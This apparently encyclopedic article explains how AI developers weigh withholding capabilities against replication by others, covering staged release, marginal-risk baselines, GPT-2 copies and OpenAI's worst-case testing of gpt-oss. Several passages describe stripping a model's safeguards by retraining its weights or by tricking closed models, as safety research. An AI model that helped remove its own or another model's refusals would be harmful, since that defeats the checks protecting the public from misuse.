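# How AI developers judge whether replication has made withholding a capability pointless

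## What AI developers withhold and why copies elsewhere matter

AI developers sometimes withhold a capability, which means they keep something their system can do from the public, wholly or in part, for fear of misuse. The system might, for example, help someone break into computers or imitate another person's voice. Other companies, universities and volunteer groups are usually working on the same problems, and one of them may eventually produce a system that can do the same thing. This is called replication, and when it happens, the first developer has to judge whether withholding the capability still protects anyone.

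The two best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-writing model, in stages over nine months in 2019. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* described it as the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had deemed too dangerous for the public. Less well-known cases came between the two. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counted Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher among the systems that their makers announced but kept entirely to themselves.

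### What a developer can keep back

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so developers guard the weights most closely.

Developers can withhold more than a model's weights. Solaiman sorted the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups: access to the model itself; material that helps outsiders study its risks, such as training data and test results; and material that helps outsiders build their own version, such as training code, training settings and a paper explaining the method. A developer can publish a great deal from one group and almost nothing from another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages, most of them on tests of the model. It describes the training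 data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, and briefly explains how Anthropic filtered the data and how its web crawler collects pages. The code and the method can matter as much as the weights for replication, since a good enough description may let outsiders rebuild a model whose weights never left the company.

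Developers can also withhold a single feature of an otherwise public product. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable user makes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the service sends them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company had set these filters conservatively, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model.

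### The steps from secrecy to open weights

Solaiman's gradient of release has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, reachable through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is really a way of moving along the gradient, pausing between steps to watch for harm. Four positions matter for judging copies.

The most restrictive option is to let only the developer's own staff use the model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far stronger than the public ones and a debate inside both companies about reserving future models for internal use. Much of the employees' worry is about whether anyone can control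 the models at all, which restricting access does not resolve. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

The next position is to give access only to vetted partners. Google did this twice in 2026. In July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for finding and repairing software flaws, for governments and trusted partners only. In September it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google planned to give access first to a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence, then to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan once it considered the model robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Developers do not always make this choice alone. At the Trump administration's request,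 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

A public service with safeguards comes further along. Anyone can use the model, but it stays on servers the developer controls (a closed model), and the developer can refuse requests, filter answers, monitor users and ban them. Policy researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane.

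At the open end, the developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can then download, run and modify. A compromise proposed in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let only credentialed researchers download the riskiest models, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Solaiman had doubts about such restrictions because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Restricting downloads makes misuse harder, but once the weights leak, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them.

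### Why only open weights are final

A developer that runs a service can switch it off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the model had been unavailable worldwide for about three weeks.

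Developers canntake back weights once they have published them. Microsoft released VibeVoice, a system that generates long spoken conversations, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it removed the speech-generating code because, according to the *VibeVoice* (2025) project page, it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then a user had uploaded a copy of the largest version, a day before Microsoft took its own down, and the Hugging Face page *vibevoice-models* still distributes it. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded and reposted the model in those hours.

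Attackers who have a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse some protective techniques.

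Shutting down a service does not recover the answers customers have already saved, which may include working attack code or enough text to train a rival model. Still, a mistaken release through a service usually does less harm than a mistaken release of weights, because the developer can stop further use.

### Preventing misuse and gaining time

Developers may withhold a capability to keep it from people who would misuse it or to give defenders time to prepare, and they often have both aims. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's restricted pilot as both a head start for defenders and a limit on wider misuse. Google DeepMind uses similar terms to describe its *Fairwind Program*, which gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access to advanced models.

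A copy affects the two aims differently. Withholding a tool keeps it from criminals only until they can get an equivalent elsewhere, so a good copy that anyone can download may defeat that aim immediately. But a copy does not undo repairs made in the time already gained. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw. A rival model released a month later could find the same flaw in old code, but could not use it against a machine with the fix installed. Anthropic seems to have expected copies when it made its plans. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the partner programme, predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On that view, the arrival of a copy does not mean that the withholding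 failed.

How much defenders gain from a delay depends on how many repairs people have installed by the time a copy arrives, and a developer that cites its head start should be able to estimate that number. In April 2026, Scientific American reported that 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so almost all of them would have been open to attack if a copy had been released to the public that week. Delay also helps less where there is nothing like a patch to apply. Withholding a voice-cloning tool for six months does not make pensioners harder to fool on the telephone unless somebody uses that time to warn them or to change how banks check who is calling.

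### Commercial motives that can pass for caution

Developers also withhold systems for reasons that have little to do with misuse, and outsiders see much the same result. A large model may cost too much to offer widely, or the company may lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants it. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that sceptics suspected Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for such reasons. Anthropic has said that safety was its only motive. Once partners' free credits ran out, it charged them $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Those prices are consistent with a model that is expensive to run, but they don't establish why the company restricted access.

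Competitive secrecy is even harder to separate from caution. Solaiman listed competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons for withholding training code and methods, and one decision can address all three. When Anthropic diverts distillation requests to a weaker model, it hinders both people who want a copy without safeguards and companies that want a cheap rival product. Publicity is another possible motive. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the Mythos announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else".

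What a copy changes depends on why the developer withheld the capability. If a developer is short of chips, a rival's release doesn't relieve the shortage, and the developer will release its own model when the chips arrive. If the two releases come a few weeks apart, observers may wrongly conclude that the first caused the second. If the developer was protecting a trade secret, it loses that reason for secrecy once a rival works out the same method, however dangerous the capability may be. The reason a developer gave, what its rivals had already released, and what observers inferred from the timing are therefore separate pieces of evidence, and the observers' inferences are the weakest.

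### Five questions in one

Asking whether anyone has replicated a withheld capability raises at least five questions: whether the copy is as good, who can get it, how its makers produced it, when it arrived, and what one more release would add.

Whether a copy is as good depends on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. On questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that test, the public already had access to something close to the frontier. The same models might not keep up over a week of laboratory planning or a long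 intrusion into a network, so a developer needs to compare models on the dangerous task itself.

A good copy of a capability may still be inaccessible. Popa and Flynn reported that Google's security agent, which calls Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times for each result, scored competitively with much larger models on CyberGym, a test built from hundreds of real software vulnerabilities. A rival company would count this as replication, but it makes no difference to a criminal without an invitation to Google's pilot. Even open weights are usable only by people with suitable hardware, though the requirements can be modest. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and the smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

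How a capability was copied indicates what the first developer could have done to stop it. Independent replication uses none of the withheld system's weights, outputs or unpublished methods, so greater secrecy would not have prevented it, and other developers can probably replicate the capability too. A copy made from stolen weights or through distillation points to a leak, which the first developer can at least try to close.

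The date a copy appeared determines the replication lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a system that others can obtain. Defenders can have gained at most this much time from the delay. Knowing the date also helps avoid the common error of attributing a developer's decision to release to a copy that appeared after the decision was made.

Even if a developer finds that the copy is good, public, independent and early, it still has to ask how much risk its own release would add to the risk that would exist without it. This marginal risk depends on what people can already get and on how much easier, cheaper or more reliable the new system would make attempts to cause harm.

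## How much a release adds to the risk that already exists

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the model is released, minus the expected harm over the same period if it is not. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from all systems. Withholding a model can prevent only the marginal part. When a developer concludes that a rival's copy has made withholding pointless, it is judging that the marginal risk is now close to zero, even though the absolute risk may be high and still rising.

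### Why an available capability can still add harm

The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does. A release can change any of these.

Suppose that in one year, 100 attackers try to break into company networks with tools that anyone can download, and 10 percent succeed, which makes 10 break-ins. A famous developer then releases a model that does much the same as those tools. Because more people have heard of the model and it is easier to use, 150 attackers try the next year and 12 percent succeed, which makes 18 break-ins. Break-ins rose by 80 percent even though the capability was already available.

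Five of the eight extra break-ins come from the 50 new attackers succeeding at the old rate of 10 percent. The rise to 12 percent adds two break-ins by the original 100 attackers and one by the new attackers. A test that compared the model with the older tools would detect only that rise. Someone who saw the two-point gap and called the model and the tools equivalent would miss most of the harm.

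In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked when a company could weaken its safeguards to match an equally capable rival without adding to misuse. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The brief calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them. If all three held, the invented figures would stay at 100 attackers and 10 break-ins, so withholding the second model would not protect anyone.

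Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. People may tolerate eight more break-ins a year but not a much smaller percentage rise in the chance of a deliberate epidemic.

Developers nonetheless prefer to work with marginal risk, and reasonably so, because comparing one model with another is much easier than estimating total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so no estimate of the total is reliable.

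### The choice of baseline

The comparison needs a baseline that describes the world without the release, and developers disagree about which baseline to use. Suppose the developer in the example will not release a model that adds more than ten break-ins a year. The figures below are also invented.

| Baseline | Break-ins under the baseline | Added by the release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 14 | Withhold |
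| Models available in 2023 | 6 | 12 | Withhold |
| The developer's own last model | 9 | 9 | Release |
| Open-weight models and other tools available now | 10 | 8 | Release |
| Rivals' closed models, if attackers could use them freely | 17 | 1 | Release |

The model is the same in every row, and so are the 18 break-ins that follow its release.

Comparing risk with a no-AI baseline measures everything that AI has added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds such a baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert estimates of how often each step of an attack would succeed without language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for particular crimes, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, and then estimates the same steps assuming every attacker makes full use of AI. The difference between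 the two estimates can help a government plan its defences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one more model.

A baseline fixed at a past date is similar, except that it includes whatever AI could do by then. The developer's own last model is a convenient baseline because the developer can test it thoroughly. Williams and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor in 2024. But if the developer also withheld its last model, attackers never had it, and comparing the new model with it makes a release look safer than it is.

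The safeguards on a rival's closed model stop some attackers from using all of its abilities. The 17 break-ins in the table would be the right baseline only if those safeguards did nothing. If they work, the release adds eight break-ins, but the developer has counted only one. Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a rival's closed model as out of reach when attackers routinely trick it into answering. They need evidence about the rival's safeguards, but rivals often keep the details to themselves.

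Open-weight models are the easiest to include in a baseline of existing risk, since anyone can download them. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with earlier ones. It calls this a "slippery slope" because each release raises the baseline for the next.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, described the drawbacks of both fixed and moving baselines in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A baseline fixed at one date is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others release with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A baseline that moves with the market accounts for such changes,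 but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many increases, each too small to cross a threshold, add up. One irresponsible release can also shift a moving baseline for every other developer.

The Forum did not settle the matter, and its members used different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft compared its models with the tools and open-weight models available at the time of assessment. Meta asked whether a model enabled an outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not.

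Chen and Alaga (2025) sorted baselines into two types in a paper that has appeared as both *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type applied. They asked developers to say which type they use, to be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found developers using a mixture of baselines.

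For a developer deciding whether to keep withholding a model, the relevant baseline is what attackers can obtain today, counting closed models only to the extent that their safeguards fail. Comparing the model with this baseline estimates how much risk withholding it prevents. The comparison cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable, because each release in a long series could add only a little risk while the total grows large. A comparison with a fixed baseline measures that accumulated increase, so a developer that publishes only one of the two figures leaves out important information.

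### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

Marginal risk entered AI policy mainly through the dispute over open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the recommendation to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which urged policymakers to compare open models with closed ones or with technology that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the recommendation into a procedure, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. It has six steps:

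1. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker and a government have different resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Show what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition, including with AI.
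6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk assessment framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. It cautioned that an incomplete study might be right about the danger but could not show by itself that open models had increased it.

They also worked through two cases themselves. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable, even though people had long made such images in Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open image models still made matters worse because users could adapt them to depict a particular person. As in the invented example, the new tool also brought in more people, since those with no special skill could use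 an adapted model once somebody had shared it, and many such models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook.

For software that finds security flaws automatically, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had good tools, there was no evidence that any had successfully used open models for this, and defenders could use the models too. They made that judgment in February 2024, before models like Claude Mythos Preview existed. As the sixth step shows, it depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders first can be read as an attempt to keep that assumption true.

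Developers cannot use the procedure alone to decide whether to release a capability. Its designers acknowledged that it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and that it covers only threats somebody has thought of.

Companies took up the idea quickly. The Frontier Model Forum made heightened marginal risk one of four features that identify the dangers its members' safety policies should cover. Measurement has lagged. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), a joint project of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, states that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

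### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared their risks with those that already existed. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this measures the model as released, whereas an attacker can retrain it.

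The OpenAI team therefore acted as an attacker, which it assumed to be a skilled group with good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team took a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the outputs its trainers want. It first made a version that complied with dangerous requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. The team then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field each. The biology version practised searching the web and learned from specialist material, and the cybersecurity version practised on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

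In biology, the team compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

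| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that textbooks leave out | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers on stages of a biological attack | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
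| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web search |

The one-point lead over o3 on practical know-how means little because some of the tests had margins of error several points wide. The similarly small deficit that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reported means little for the same reason.

The long-answer test shows how much the worst case can differ from the model as released. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. On questions about errors in published procedures, even the retrained model scored below the experts' 54 percent.

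Retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model had to chain several steps into a full attack, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Many failures occurred because the models managed time badly, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

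The cybersecurity test compared gpt-oss only with o3, which is not an open-weight model. The test supported the claim that gpt-oss was too weak in absolute terms to be very dangerous, but it did not measure how much the model added to what attackers could already download. Eight months later, Mythos Preview showed how quickly such an absolute claim could stop being true of new models.

### How the results entered the decision

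Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised it to that level. For biology only, OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

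OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through its work. It reported that these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly raise the state of the art in biology. gpt-oss might have looked like a larger step a few months earlier. Rivals' releases clearly figured in OpenAI's stated reasoning, but this does not show that OpenAI would have withheld gpt-oss without them, because the model had also passed the absolute test.

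Outside experts from SecureBio and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method, as did the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. One result was a new biology test built from procedures that experts wrote down from their own laboratory work, so models could not have seen the answers online.

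Some of the test's weaknesses bias its results in opposite directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them and exaggerated how far gpt-oss went beyond them. But it used small training sets and basic tools, so it may also have underestimated what a determined group with better data could get out of gpt-oss.

A larger gap is that the scores bear only on the chance that an attempt succeeds, not on how many people will try. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk, and that ease of retraining or running a model could matter too. An open model from the maker of ChatGPT might attract people who had never considered Kimi K2, and the smaller gpt-oss model needs only modest hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers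 could study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release could then add risk through those closed models, which the scores would miss.

None of this makes the release a mistake. OpenAI had good evidence that gpt-oss advanced biological capability only slightly, but much weaker evidence about how many more people would misuse it. Wallace and colleagues called the results noisy and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small advances could add up to a dangerous level.

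### Worst-case testing in 2026

By 2026, retraining a model as an attacker would had become a standard recommendation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as essential to any worst-case assessment of open weights, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before release. They argue that the test should assume a wealthy, expert attacker, because a single professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download and run.

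Their framework describes the recent release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Citing the risk of misuse, its developers first had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access through a service, and published the weights only after finishing their safety evaluations. The framework gives no scores for a maliciously retrained version, so this case is a better example of staged release than of measuring marginal risk.

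Tse and colleagues would also decide how much scrutiny a model gets by comparing it with the best closed models. A model beyond that frontier would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. This is practical, but it uses the baseline in the last row of the invented table. The best closed model might be able to plan a serious attack but have safeguards that usually prevent it. A somewhat less capable open-weight model would count as behind the frontier, yet it could still be the first such tool that attackers can use without being monitored.

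## Is the copy as good? GPT-2 and its replications

Comparing a withheld model with what people can already get requires a way to decide when two models are equally capable. In 2019 researchers compared GPT-2 with other models in several ways and got different answers. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI explained its decisions at each step, several people who built copies wrote about them, and Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with many of those involved.

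GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. When a user typed an opening, the model continued it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. It turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story that named a biologist from the University of La Paz. Users often needed several attempts to get a good passage, but earlier models had written much less coherently.

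### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (Its first documents give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.) On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest, with a paper and some of the code, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says OpenAI did this because it feared people might use the models to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

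In May OpenAI released the 355M model and began calling its approach "staged release". It judged this model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and believed many groups could already train something similar. "This evolving replication landscape has informed our decision-making," it wrote. Nobody had yet published a copy of the full model, so OpenAI was responding to what others could build.

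The 774M model followed in August. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published with the model, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported finding some talk of misuse on public forums but no actual misuse. They also described many useful applications, such as completing programmers' code. OpenAI planned to release the full 1.5B model in a few months unless its research partners' findings, or misuse of the 774M model, changed its mind. It released the full model on 5 November.

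### A copy that fell short

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he promised to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google had also let him use its specialised chips for free, which he estimated was worth about $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need".

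Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the mystique around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive to him. The day after his announcement, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and some of the model's developers explained to him on a call how propagandists might use it. He still leaned towards release. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the safety of very advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers would one day build something dangerous and would need to be able to delay its release without others undercutting them. Leahy agreed immediately, and on 13 June he announced that he would withhold his copy.

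He also published corrected measurements that day, after OpenAI had helped him test the model. Leahy's *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) gives these scores, where lower is better:

| Test text | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Leahy's model (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

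Leahy concluded that his model probably wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had therefore not replicated GPT-2, although people had argued for a week as if he had. Rowan Zellers, a researcher who had built a similar model, shared the announcement as evidence that even an undergraduate could defeat OpenAI's policy.

The model had the right number of parameters, and Leahy used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. But he had to guess some unpublished training settings, used a different method of adjusting the weights, and collected his own data. He missed the problem in his first evaluation because he had let test material mix with the training data, so the model had already seen some of the answers.

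Leahy's failure was weak evidence that GPT-2 was hard to copy. He thought he had found the faults in his model and could easily fix them. He also thought someone might save computing power by starting from the flawed version. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy could have got much better results with another month and more data.

### OpenGPT-2 and its rivals

In August, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 independently, without OpenAI's withheld weights or data. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* how they adapted the code of Zellers's model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description of it. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates, very short documents and text in other languages. OpenAI had not published its filtering rules, so they could not tell whether theirs matched.

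They put the cost of training at about $50,000. According to Shevlane, the whole project used $500,000 of free computing from Google, mostly on experiments that proved unnecessary because the first of the students' ten models was the best. Aaron Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000. Shevlane concluded that Google supported such projects partly to promote its chips, which for a time were much easier than Nvidia's to use for models of this kind.

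Gokaslan and colleagues reported prediction scores similar to OpenAI's on most test texts. Shevlane read the scores as generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than the 774M model's. Gokaslan and colleagues published their model's weights, arguing that many others could do the same work and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

OpenAI had said in August, shortly before OpenGPT-2 appeared, that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It published neither a list of them nor any scores, so outsiders could not tell whether those models were closer to OpenGPT-2 or to Leahy's. Other groups built comparable or larger models in the open:

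| Model and makers | Largest version | What the makers published in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grover (University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI) | Comparable to the full GPT-2 | Smaller versions in May, the largest in September |
| A model for detection research (Facebook and Harvard) | 1.4 billion parameters | A paper, but not the model |
| Megatron (Nvidia) | 8.3 billion | Training code, but not the weights |
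| OpenGPT-2 (Brown University) | 1.5 billion | The full model, in August |
| CTRL (Salesforce) | 1.6 billion | The full model, in September |

Hugging Face, a company that publishes language software, trained its own version and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger of fake news was overstated. The Grover team also held back its largest model at first, but released it because several other large models were already public. By the end of September, anyone could download at least three models roughly as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

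### What the measurements could and could not show

The scores in Leahy's table measure perplexity, the usual test of how well a language model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. On the Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely words, and Leahy's model as if it were choosing among 44.

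Perplexity is easy to measure and good at exposing a failed copy. It is less useful for judging small differences, because it depends on the test text and on how closely the training data resembled it. GPT-2 lowered the previous record only from 18.3 to 17.48 on one collection of Wikipedia articles, but from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA. A researcher joked on Twitter that the 0.8-point improvement on the Wikipedia articles must have made the model dangerous. Perplexity also doesn't measure how easily someone could get the model to write a persuasive lie.

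Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, have a similar limitation. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the previous record was 63.7 and humans scored above 92. It trailed specialised systems at summarising and translating. Shevlane points out that GPT-2 was at best slightly better at sorting and classifying text than BERT, which Google had already published. Anyone worried about automated surveillance of messages could therefore have said in February that an equivalent already existed. GPT-2 was clearly ahead only at writing text.

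Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge the models' writing. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

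| Model | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 |
| 774M | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. But the largest produced more of the most convincing stories. Nineteen readers gave its stories full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. That matters if a propagandist generates many stories and publishes only the best. Readers also excused errors when a story seemed plausible, so a less accurate copy might have deceived them almost as well. However, the researchers did not test the copies and used only one news event.

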